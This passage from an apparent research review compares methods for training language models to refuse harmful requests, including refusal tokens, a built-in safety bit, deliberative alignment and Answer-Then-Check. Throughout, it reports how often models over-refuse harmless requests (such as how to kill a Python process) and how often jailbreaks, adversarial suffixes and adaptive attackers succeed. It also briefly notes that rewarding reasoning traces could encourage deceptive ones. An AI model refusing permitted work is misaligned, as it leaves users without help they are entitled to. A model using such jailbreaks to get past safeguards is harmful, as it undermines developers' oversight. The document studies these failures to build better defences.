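The table shows refusal rates on 1,379 CoCoNot test questions. "Wrong refusals" are refusals of the similar-looking questions that the model should answer. F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that were right with the share of necessary refusals that it made. A perfect score is 1.

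| Version | Humanizing (%) | Indeterminate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Safety (%) | Unsupported (%) | Wrong refusals (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 84.0 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 18.2 | 0.918 |
| One refuse token | 87.8 | 85.8 | 90.7 | 99.5 | 90.4 | 13.3 | 0.940 |
| One refuse token, threshold 0.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 100 | 94.8 | 22.8 | 0.938 |
| Five refuse tokens | 85.2 | 85.6 | 88.8 | 99.2 | 85.4 | 11.6 | 0.935 |
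| Five refuse tokens, threshold 0.1 for humanizing and indeterminate | 90.1 | 93.6 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 11.9 | 0.946 |

Training with one refuse token improved refusals even without a threshold, and average accuracy on general tests barely changed (61.6% to 62.0%). The token reduced wrong refusals only when the training data included harmless questions that resemble ones the model should refuse. When the researchers left those out, the model wrongly refused 31.8% of such questions without the token and 32.9% with it.

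The category thresholds raised refusals in the two selected categories by 5 and 8 percentage points and left wrong refusals almost unchanged. Applying the same threshold to the single token raised wrong refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. The researchers chose the 0.1 threshold using the same questions they reported results on, so the benefit may be smaller on new questions.

The scores in the safety column hardly change, because the model already refused 99.2% of unsafe requests without a token. Most of the improvement is in the other categories, so these results are weak evidence about harmful requests that are hard to recognise.

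The categories also overlap. When the researchers switched the tokens off one at a time, each change mostly affected that token's category, but the model still refused humanizing requests under other tokens. For instance, it could refuse a request for stock tips because it has no live market data.

### Replies that depart from the token

Jain and colleagues caution that "the association of refusal tokens with refusal messages is not guaranteed". In their main test, the single-token model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times after writing the refuse token, so it followed that token 97% of the time. After the respond token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times, following the token 86% of the time. Many of the 29 answers were to humanizing requests. For example, when asked for its opinion on climate change, the model said it had no opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus.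 The researchers consider this reply appropriate.

They also tested the models on XSTest, which pairs its 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones. With the refuse token available, the single-token model refused 90.5% of the harmful prompts and 16.4% of the harmless ones. When forced to write the respond token every time, it still refused 63.5% of the harmful prompts and 5.6% of the harmless ones. The token therefore strongly influences the reply but doesn't fully determine it. Ma and colleagues' trained models similarly often refused after a forced COMPLY label. Being able to refuse after a respond token helps when the verdict is wrong, but it also means a developer can't turn refusals off completely by adjusting the threshold.

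### A safety bit inside the network

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built the verdict into the network by putting a small module between the lower and upper layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. The module reads the whole prompt and computes a score z. The *safety bit* s is 1 (safe) if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The module combines s with some randomly drawn bits, which mainly affect wording, and passes the result to the upper layers. A refusal token appears once, at the start of the reply, but the same safety bit is supplied at every position.

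The researchers first trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. They then froze this classifier and trained the upper layers on 9,000 ordinary instructions. Each instruction appeared twice, once with a helpful answer and s = 1, and once with a stock refusal and s = 0. The prompt is the same both times, so only the bit indicates which reply is correct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same idea when they paired each harmful request with two opposite priority rules.

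Any dependence of the reply on the safety bit must come from the second stage of training, because the architecture alone does not guarantee it. When the model is in use, the other bits are random and carry no information about the request. But the model gives the same answer to a factual question whichever random bits it draws, so information about the request must reach the upper layers directly from the lower ones. In principle, that information could outweigh the safety bit.

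That training taught the model to refuse when the bit is 0, but when the bit is 1, the model still relies on whatever safety training it already had. When the researchers set the bit to 0 by hand, the model refused every XSTest prompt, harmful or harmless. When they set it to 1, the model answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts and refused 39.0% of the harmful ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%.

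The main problem is detecting which prompts are harmful. When the module set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only 32.8% of the harmless ones. If the bit affects replies as it did in the manual tests, the module must have labelled about 66% of the harmless prompts unsafe. It had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out examples, but all its safe examples came from one collection of ordinary instructions and all its unsafe ones from a different collection, so it could do well by recognising alarming words. In one published case, the model refused to explain how to kill a Python process.

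This over-refusal makes the low harmful compliance less impressive. On three collections of harmful questions, each asked in four ways, average compliance fell from 24.1% to about 2%. The abstract's range of 0–0.7% matches only two of the collections. On the third, the model complied with 2.8% to 3.4% of plain requests and with 18.6% to 20.4% of requests followed by a suffix designed to defeat safety training. A version of the original model that Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned only on the helpful answers complied with 5.8% of the requests with the suffix.

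The module also made the model less capable. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.2% to 41.7%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 36.1% to 24.0%. The researchers attribute the GSM8K result to a lack of mathematics in the training data and to information lost in the module. The lost information seems more important, because the version fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the module scored 33.6%. They tested only this small model, so the effect on larger ones is unknown.

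### Deciding before the reasoning starts

For a reasoning model, the verdict can come before the whole reasoning trace. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that distilled R1 models were much safer with their reasoning switched off. They used this in a training method called PreSafe, which has three steps:

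1. **Collect decisions.** A safer model, such as the same model with reasoning off, answers a set of requests. The researchers record whether it refuses each one and train a small classifier to predict this.
2. **Shape the activations.** The classifier assigns a refusal probability to each request in a larger set. During training, a simple linear layer has to predict the same probability from the reasoning model's activations on the request, before the model has written anything.
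3. **Train the replies.** At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason as usual about harmless ones.

The training error is the error from fine-tuning plus a weight λ times the error of the linear layer's predictions. After training, the researchers discard the classifier and the linear layer. The finished model writes no separate verdict, so developers have no label to read or threshold to adjust. PreSafe is closer to refusal-only training with an additional signal about what the activations should represent.

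That signal makes a large difference for disguised requests. The researchers trained a 7B model on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 benign requests, then repeated the training with λ set to zero, which left fine-tuning alone. On StrongREJECT, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, harmful compliance was 66.0% before training, 11.2% with fine-tuning alone and 5.4% with the full method. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, the figures were 64.4%, 53.6% and 18.8%. Fine-tuning alone taught the model to refuse most plain requests, but most of the improvement on disguised ones came from the linear layer.

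With PreSafe, harmful compliance across six models was 2.9% to 7.1% on StrongREJECT and 14.0% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. Reasoning scores stayed close to the originals for the two models the researchers tested. The trained models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 ordinary instructions, but two of the untrained models already scored above 10%. That is surprisingly high, so the measure may also count other failures to answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that contain alarming words, where over-refusal is usually worst.

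Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for the point at which these reasoning models stop leaning towards refusal. They compared three distilled R1 models with ordinary models from the same families. In each ordinary model, they identified directions in the activations associated with refusal, then measured how far both models' activations pointed that way at each token:

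Sₜ = (1/L) Σₗ (hₗ,ₜ · vₗ).

Here h is the activation at layer l and token t, v is the refusal direction for that layer, and L is the number of layers. On harmful requests, the two models had fairly similar values while processing the prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's value dropped sharply, which the researchers call *Onset Refusal Collapse*. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found a similar drop at the end of the trace, just before the answer.

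The drop is not a reliable sign of an unsafe reply. One of the models also showed it on harmless requests. Relative to the size of the signal, the gap with the ordinary model widened by 189% for the 8B model and only 20% for the 7B, although the 7B model complied with more harmful requests. Part of the drop may occur because these models nearly always start a trace with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse.

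However, changing the first token changes the outcome. When the researchers forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety", harmful compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B. This fits evidence that researchers can sometimes predict the outcome from activations at the very start of a trace.

Their method, SafeToken, replaces that word with a new token added at the end of every request. They train only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it to the model, on 1,000 examples. For the 8B model, they learn 4,096 numbers and leave about eight billion parameters fixed. The 8B model's harmful compliance on StrongREJECT was 2.2% with the token at the end of the request, but 41.9% with a token trained the same way and placed before the request.

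Each cell in the table gives the results for the untreated model, a fixed opening sentence ("Let's think about safety first.") and SafeToken, in that order. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Accuracy, GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 8B | 37.3 / 10.5 / 2.2 | 50.8 / 29.8 / 23.2 | 5.2 / 22.4 / 11.6 | 46.0 / 41.4 / 42.9 |
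| Distilled R1, 7B | 49.2 / 24.6 / 4.8 | 52.7 / 35.8 / 24.9 | 13.2 / 38.0 / 37.2 | 52.0 / 39.9 / 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 39.8 / 18.4 / 16.4 | 1.6 / 6.0 / 11.2 | 53.5 / 61.1 / 46.0 |

SafeToken is clearly better than the fixed sentence on the two R1 models. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed sentence gives similar safety to SafeToken, fewer wrongful refusals and much better science scores, and it requires no training.

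Unlike a refusal token, SafeToken is the same for every request and contains no verdict. It can make the model act on a harmfulness signal the model already has, but it adds no information about which requests are harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason for its weaker results on WildJailbreak, where a request's disguise may keep the model from recognizing the harm.

### A bare label or a stated reason

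A label can be short because it leaves out the reason, but *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides evidence that leaving it out has a drawback. Kim and Kim split the refusals in a safety-training dataset into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then trained four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses.

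The table gives results for two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B first and Mistral-7B second. Over-refusal includes partial refusals and evasive answers. Harmful compliance is measured on MaliciousInstruct, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Safety responses in training | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 61 / 51 | 2 / 0 |
| Statement within the rationale | 42 / 43 | 3 / 2 |
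| Rationale, then statement | 40 / 40 | 4 / 2 |
| Statement only | 52 / 44 | 2 / 1 |
| Rationale only | 29 / 25 | 6 / 6 |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 34 / 31 | 2 / 3 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 20 / 17 | 5 / 8 |

Over-refusal was highest when the statement came first and lowest when the response had no statement and named the requested act. Harmful compliance was a few percentage points higher without the statement. On four tests that include jailbreaks, models trained only on a rationale were about as safe as those trained on a statement followed by a rationale. The difference in over-refusal also appeared in models with more than 70 billion parameters.

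Kim and Kim think a stock opening teaches the model to associate alarming words with refusal. To test this, they added the opening only to training responses whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model helpfully answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while its answers to questions about killing or drugs changed little.

The wording of the opening only partly explains the over-refusal. With "Thank you for asking!" before each rationale instead of a refusal, Llama's over-refusal on XSTest was still 56%. Using 15 different refusal statements brought it down to 45%, still well above the 29% for rationales alone. A fixed opening concentrates the decision in the first token, where the model can reduce its training error by reacting to a few words in the request. Training on a rationale that names the requested act pushes the model to learn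 what the request is for.

A refusal token is also a fixed opening, so it could have the same problem, but Jain and colleagues' results suggest that suitable training data can prevent it. Their token reduced wrong refusals when the data included harmless questions that resembled ones to refuse, each with a response that began with the respond token. The model then had to learn what distinguished the two groups. Kim and Kim used no such harmless examples, so their findings apply most directly to datasets where only the refusals share an opening.

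Ma and colleagues' results also support writing the reason before the verdict. Their decision-only model refused more harmless requests than the model that wrote its reason first. AltTrain's sentence puts the verdict first, so the reason can only explain a verdict the model has already given.

Putting the reason first can make it harder for developers to adjust the threshold. When a refusal token comes first, its probability depends only on the conversation so far and can take intermediate values for borderline requests. Once the model has written that a request would help someone commit a crime, the probability of a "harmful" verdict is likely to be close to 1, so changing the threshold would make little difference.

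## OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which reasons over a written policy

In the methods described so far, a model learns from examples what counts as harmful, or relies on its earlier training. In December 2024, OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes training reasoning models to recall the relevant part of a written safety policy in their reasoning trace, work out what it requires, and then reply.

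OpenAI designed deliberative alignment to fix two weaknesses in ordinary safety training. The model has to answer immediately, even when a case is complicated, and it has to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples instead of learning them directly. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's short summary of the work, argues that inferring the rules this way wastes data and leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests poorly defined.

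Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, also starts from written principles. A model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and to label which of two answers is better. Developers then train only on the revised answers and the labels, so the trained model never learns the text of the principles. Deliberative alignment also trains the model on the reasoning that cites the policy.

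Guan and colleagues decided against putting the whole policy in every prompt because the detailed policy for a single kind of harm takes up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the policies for every kind together would not fit in the model's input. Most requests are harmless, so reading pages of rules each time would also slow the model down for little benefit.

### From policy text to trained behaviour

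OpenAI's policy has separate parts for categories such as harassment, violence, self-harm and illicit behaviour. Each part defines its terms and describes which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse and which need a *safe completion*, a reply that helps without providing anything dangerous. Style guidelines describe how to write each kind of reply.

The training has five steps:

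1. **Generate examples.** OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The model receives a conversation, the detailed policy for that conversation's category and a summary of the other categories. Its instructions are to cite the relevant passages and decide whether to comply, refuse or give a safe completion. It writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
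2. **Filter them.** A second reasoning model acts as a judge. It reads the conversation, the trace, the answer and the policy, and gives a score. It does this several times for each example, and the researchers use the lowest score, because a single reading may miss a problem. They keep only the high-scoring examples.
3. **Remove the policy.** The researchers delete the policy and the added instructions, leaving the original conversation, the trace and the answer.
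4. **Fine-tune.** The helpful-only model learns to write the trace and the answer from the conversation alone.
5. **Apply reinforcement learning.** The model answers further requests, and the judge scores the answers against the policy. This time the judge does not see the trace.

The third step forces the model to learn the policy. Let x be the conversation, P the policy, c the trace and y the answer. The examples come from the original model's distribution p(c,y|x,P), but fine-tuning minimises

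−log p(c|x) − log p(y|x,c),

where P no longer appears. The model can predict a trace that cites the policy only if it has stored enough of the policy in its parameters. The first term trains the assessment, and the second trains the reply that follows it, so fine-tuning works on both detection and adherence.

Using the lowest score makes the filter stricter. If one reading misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, three independent readings would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Readings by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

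During filtering, the judge is instructed to rate the quality of the trace as well as the answer. Guan and colleagues hide the trace from the judge during reinforcement learning because rewarding traces directly could encourage deceptive ones, but the traces have already been through one round of selection during filtering.

People wrote the policy, but OpenAI emphasises that they wrote none of the traces or answers. Some conversations also come with a label for the ideal response, which may be from a person or a model. The judge receives this label as another AI's opinion and has to explain whether it agrees.

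### One request, and three possible outcomes

In one published example, a user asks o1, one of the resulting models, how to create a "high-fidelity disabled person parking placard". In its trace, o1 reasons that the user presumably wants help forging an official document and that the policy requires a refusal. The policy forbids advice or instructions that help someone plan or carry out non-violent wrongdoing. o1 replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

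The short reply also follows the policy. Under the style guidelines, a refusal should briefly apologize and say that the model can't help. It should refer to the request only in general terms and should not recommend professional help.

o1 paraphrases the rule in a sentence instead of quoting it, and its verdict depends on the word "presumably". Someone making props for a film could ask the same question. The policy tells the model what to do about forgery, but the model has to judge for itself whether the request is about forgery.

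Some requests need more than a verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful". In another example, a user writes that they have been feeling down and are thinking about not continuing with life. A bare refusal or an ordinary answer that misses the danger could hurt this person. The policy puts statements of suicidal intent in the safe-completion group. o1 classifies the message this way in its trace and chooses a reply that offers sympathy and sources of help without discussing methods. The reply includes a crisis line and suggests contacting emergency services, a professional or someone the user trusts. The same policy allows educational discussion of suicide, so the outcome depends on what the user asks for as well as the topic.

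In the third example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of a sentence that requests a sexual story the policy forbids. o1's reasoning alternates between the ban and an exception for translating or summarising text the user has supplied. It concludes that the exception applies, and o1 translates the sentence.

### The results from 2024

Guan and colleagues compared three OpenAI reasoning models with GPT-4o, then the company's main model without a reasoning trace. The table shows failure rates, converted from the success rates they reported for avoiding unsafe replies and over-refusal.

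| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies to difficult requests from real users (%) | 20 | 6.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Safety against the strongest jailbreaks (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | 12 | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Over-refusal, translating or transforming the user's text (%) | 72 | 28 | 11 | 11 |
| Over-refusal, other requests that the policy allows (%) | 31 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
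| Safe completions about self-harm in the required style (%) | 4 | 1 | 92 | 87 |

The jailbreak test combines 60 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT with 35 jailbreak techniques. For each request, the score counts only the most successful tenth of the techniques, so o1's 0.88 does not mean it complied with 12% of all the prompts. Human reviewers also graded the replies from 1 (no help with the forbidden request) to 5 (the most help). o1 averaged 1.02 and GPT-4o 1.335.

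These comparisons can't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because the reasoning models differ from GPT-4o in other ways too. In the human review, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 on the jailbreak measure, almost the same as o1's 0.92, so OpenAI's method was not the only way to reach this level of robustness in 2024. On ordinary toxic conversations, GPT-4o already gave acceptable replies 98% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

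Guan and colleagues also varied how much o1 could reason before answering. With more reasoning, it resisted jailbreaks better and followed the complicated style rules for medical and legal advice more closely. How often it over-refused and how well it followed the style rules for plain refusals hardly changed. The researchers suggest that extra reasoning helps mainly on harder tasks, such as recognizing a disguised harmful request or applying a long set of guidelines.

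### Which parts of the training matter

To separate the effects of the two training stages, the researchers trained versions of a smaller model, o1-mini, with safety data in fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, in both stages or in neither. On unsafe content, jailbreaks and style, the version with safety data in both stages did much better than the version with none, and the versions with it in one stage fell in between. The researchers think fine-tuning teaches the model to reason about safety and reinforcement learning teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively.

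Safety training increased over-refusal in this experiment. So although o1 over-refuses less than GPT-4o, an older model, that isn't evidence that deliberative alignment itself reduces over-refusal.

Guan and colleagues also tried a model that had no safety training but was given a policy in its prompt. It behaved less safely than the fully trained model, and often less safely than the model that had safety data only in fine-tuning. They conclude that training the policy into the model is more reliable. The comparison is somewhat biased towards training, because the prompt contained only summaries of the policies, while the training examples drew on the detailed versions.

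Another test measured how often the trace mentioned the right part of the policy. The researchers searched each trace for sentences containing words such as "policy" or "allowed", then had another model identify the category those sentences came from.

| Correct outcome | Right category without safety training (%) | Right category with full training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 27 | 75 |
| Give a safe completion | 21 | 91 |
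| Comply | 9 | 54 |

The 54% figure is not a concern, because a model does not need to mention a policy when it answers a harmless question. For requests that the model should refuse, a quarter of the traces did not mention the right category. The test was also lenient, since a general remark that illegal content is not allowed counted as a reference to the policy on illicit behaviour. The model can cite the right category and still reach the wrong verdict, and Guan and colleagues do not report how often the reply followed the verdict.

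The best evidence that the training generalises comes from an experiment in which OpenAI removed all encoded and non-English examples from the safety data. The resulting model still resisted encoded jailbreaks on 97% of forbidden requests, compared with 95% for the model trained on the full safety data and 65% for one without safety training. On jailbreaks translated into other languages, its rate was 69%, compared with 68% and 44% for the other two.

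Guan and colleagues see this result as support for teaching the rules directly. But refusal-only training might also generalise to encoded requests if the model can decode them. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same requests without the policy. The version with safety data only in reinforcement learning comes closest to this comparison, because it learned from a judge's scores without first imitating traces that cited the policy. It did worse than the full method, but it also received less safety training.

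### Use in later models

OpenAI used the fine-tuning stage for all of its o-series reasoning models, and added the judge's reward in reinforcement learning for o1 and o3-mini. It is less clear how much of this pipeline the company still uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both credit reasoning with helping models to "follow specific guidelines and model policies we've set". That is the aim of deliberative alignment, but neither card's account of training names the method or describes its stages.

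The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its StrongREJECT test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several turns. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. It also trained Astra to follow stricter rules for users under 18 and to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk.

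### Objections to reasoning from a written policy

Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, two bloggers who often write about AI, discussed deliberative alignment in early 2025. Both thought it worked well for deciding which chatbot requests to refuse, but they had doubts about relying on it for much more capable systems.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz (2025) worries that OpenAI is reducing safety to not technically breaking rules written in English. A reader commenting on the post points out that a rule against causing some harm doesn't specify what a model should do when an action has a small chance of causing it, or when every available action breaks some rule. Another reader describes machine operators who sometimes have to exceed a documented limit in an emergency, relying on safety margins that aren't in any manual.

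One reply is that following rules can involve judgement. Courts regularly apply laws to situations the drafters did not foresee, and good judges consider a law's purpose when a literal reading would be absurd. o1 did something similar on a small scale when it weighed a ban against an exception in the translation example, but that exception was part of the policy. The machine operators' problem is harder because the knowledge they need is not written down, and a model would have to get it from somewhere else.

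Mowshowitz also distinguishes getting a model to follow rules from writing rules worth following. Deliberative alignment helps only with the first, and if the policy contains a mistake, the judge will reward the model for repeating it. Alexander (2025), in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, likewise argues that the policy's contents deserve more attention, especially whose instructions come first. By his account, OpenAI's written rules at the time took priority over the instructions of the business using the model, which took priority over the user's. He thinks the order will matter much more once AI systems have a large role in the economy and the military. Putting the company or the government first could give a few people enormous power, while telling the model to do whatever is most ethical would leave much to its interpretation.

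The best defence of a written policy is that people can read, criticise and correct it, which is much harder with a large collection of labelled examples. Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing, but changing the document doesn't change a model already trained on it. OpenAI rewrote its guidelines for safe completions after releasing o1-preview. That model followed the new style for self-harm only 1% of the time, while o1, which was trained on the new guidelines, followed it 92% of the time.

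OpenAI keeps the text of some rules in the prompt. It does this with GPT-5.5's rules on when to ask the user to confirm an action, partly so that it can update them quickly. Even a clear rule can be difficult to apply consistently. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on a test of hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the low score to translation requests, which its policy allows.

Another objection is that the method is circular, since an AI judge decides which AI-written answers to reward. Mowshowitz argues that this could entrench any mistakes in the starting model, and that human checks afterwards would catch only the errors people can recognise. Alexander, writing earlier, also notes the circularity but thinks the method makes more sense than it seems to, because understanding a rule is different from obeying it. A person who wants to stop using a certain word can notice every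 slip, and so can train himself out of the habit. Similarly, a model that does well in college-level mathematics can presumably understand a content policy, and only needs to learn to act on it. This argument is convincing for clear rules but less so for borderline cases, where the judge may misread the policy in the same way as the model that wrote the answer.

Mowshowitz also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not deliberate, so attackers would develop new ones aimed at the reasoning. OpenAI later tested with adaptive attackers, which partly addresses this.

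### What remains of the original model

The original paper gives little evidence of how well the method works outside OpenAI. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, April 2026) tested a similar pipeline on open models. Seven reasoning models taught six ordinary models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, making 42 teacher-student pairs. Each teacher wrote traces and answers with a safety policy in its prompt, and a guard model filtered them. The researchers then removed the policy, fine-tuned each student on the filtered examples and applied reinforcement learning using the guard model's scores. Unlike OpenAI's model, which learned from its own traces, these students learned to imitate another model's reasoning.

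Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves but didn't always produce safer students. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the student Gemma-3-1B complied 18.2% of the time after learning from a 1.5B teacher and 41.0% after an 8B teacher. Qwen2.5-14B did the opposite, complying 22.2% of the time with the 1.5B teacher and 9.8% with the 8B one. Weak teachers also damaged the students' other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B scored 44.2% on the mathematics test GSM8K after learning from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 77.4% after the 8B one.

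When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had produced an unsafe reply produced a safe one more than half the time. The student models had learned to deliberate, and even their unsafe replies usually contained reasoning.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each trained student with the same model before this training. They used KL divergence, as Qi and colleagues did in their study of shallow refusals, and found that the two versions' predictions were closer on unsafe replies than on safe ones. They concluded that the remaining unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. They studied unsafe replies in general and did not trace particular kinds of harm. The evidence is a correlation, but it fits the idea that training had changed the model's behaviour less where its replies were unsafe.

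The difference was clearer in the models' activations. For each reply, the researchers took the activations at the last token from the trained and original models, h₁ and h₂, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖).

A value of 1 means the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Unsafe replies tended to have higher values. To avoid them, the researchers generate eight replies and return the one with the lowest similarity. This method needs no further training.

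Using activations from the twelfth layer, the method lowered harmful compliance by an average of 31.3% on WildJailbreak, 35.4% on StrongREJECT and 28.2% on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice. These are relative reductions, so a drop of 31.3% would take a rate of 20% to about 14%. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 35.3%, 48.0% and 21.9% respectively. Choosing the best layer for each model and test gave larger reductions, but developers would not know the best layer in advance.

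Picking one of the eight replies at random made almost no difference on average, so the similarity measure contains useful information. Picking the reply the student was most confident in made harmful compliance much worse.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows WildJailbreak results for five students of the 8B teacher, before reinforcement learning. "With selection" means choosing the least similar of eight replies.

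| Student | Harmful compliance before training (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | With selection (%) | GSM8K accuracy, without / with selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 14.3 / 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 36.4 / 38.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 31.8 / 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 43.1 / 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 77.4 / 70.8 |

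Fine-tuning made four of these students much safer but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B on this test. Selection then made Qwen2.5-7B less safe and much worse at mathematics, although it reduced the model's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak when the teacher was the 1.5B or 7B model. Across all pairs, selection reduced accuracy by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, in relative terms. Pathmanathan and Huang understate this loss by calling it minimal.

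In a smaller test, an attacking model revised its jailbreak over eight rounds. The attack succeeded on 68% of requests to the original Qwen2.5-7B and 18% after deliberative alignment. For Llama-3.2-1B, the training lowered the attack's success rate only from 88% to 68%. Selection left Qwen's rate at 18% and lowered Llama's to 66%, so it adds little against an attacker who can keep trying.

The same guard model filtered the training data, provided the reward and judged the final replies, so the students may have learned to pass that guard's checks in particular. Selection also takes a lot of compute, because the system has to finish eight replies and run the original model on each before the user sees anything.

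## Judging a draft of the answer instead of the request

Most of the assessments described so far judge the request before the model has worked out an answer, so they can miss harm that only becomes apparent in the answer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims. When the input stated the aim explicitly, the models avoided fulfilling it 100% of the time on average. When they had to infer the same aim from fragments, with no other text added, the average fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on the kind of inference. In long inputs, the average was 40% to 46% for inferred aims and at least 95% for explicit ones.

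The researchers counted a reply as safe unless a judge model gave it the highest score for fulfilling the aim, so these are not quite refusal rates. The averages also cover large differences between models. On the short inputs with inferred aims, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 76% to 92% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only 7% to 9%. All 15 models predate the current generation.

The models can usually infer the overall aim from the fragments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b inferred harmless aims from similar fragments at least 95% of the time, even in long inputs where it replied safely to as few as 40% of the harmful requests. Fu and colleagues also sorted this model's unsafe replies by what had gone wrong. With low reasoning effort, it failed to recognise the aim as harmful in 72.7% of all cases, and in another 20.3% it gave a warning but complied anyway. With high effort, these figures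 fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, so the extra reasoning mainly helped the model recognise harmful aims.

Safety training also helped, but it greatly increased over-refusal. STAR-1, the rival to AltTrain mentioned earlier, raised the share of safe replies to inferred aims from 34% to 55% in a distilled R1 model. Another method, SafePath, raised it to 82%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with STAR-1 and to 41.2% with SafePath.

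### Answering first, then checking

If the harm appears only in the answer, the model can work out the answer before judging it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, call this Answer-Then-Check. They argue that a jailbreak can disguise the purpose of a request, but that the purpose often becomes obvious once the model starts to answer. Their trained models write three things:

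1. **A summary of the intended answer.** In one to five sentences, the model describes what it would say, even if that is harmful.
2. **A safety analysis.** The model compares the summary with the relevant part of a safety policy and decides whether it may give the answer.
3. **The reply.** The model writes the full answer or declines.

The user sees only the third part. If x is the request, s the summary, a the analysis and y the reply, the model generates them with probability

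p(s|x) · p(a|x,s) · p(y|x,s,a).

The analysis here depends on the draft s as well as the request x, whereas methods that judge the request use x alone. The draft may contain evidence that the request doesn't.

Judging a draft answer can help a model recognise harmless requests as well as harmful ones. One model trained this way was asked how to kill the lights in a room. It first summarised an answer about wall switches, dimmers and circuit breakers, then found no policy violation in its analysis and answered the question. A model trained with STAIR-DPO, a rival method that reasons about the request, wrote that "kill the lights" could mean damaging them and refused.

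The training set has 80,426 examples, and 56% are harmless. The harmless examples include 29,072 requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model can't learn to refuse everything that looks like one. Most safety-trained models would refuse to write the harmful answers, so the researchers used a model without safety training. A second model summarised the answers and a third wrote the analyses. The researchers told the third model whether each summary broke the policy, so it only had to explain the verdict. They used the guard model Llama Guard to discard harmful requests with safe answers and harmless requests with unsafe ones, and then removed self-contradictory analyses.

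They also trained a version with reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, the reward is 0.45 for a safe summary, 0.45 for a safe reply and 0.1 for the right format. For harmless ones, part of the reward depends on not refusing.

The table shows harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, over-refusal on XSTest, and average accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The StrongREJECT figures are averages over plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak. Each cell lists Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second.

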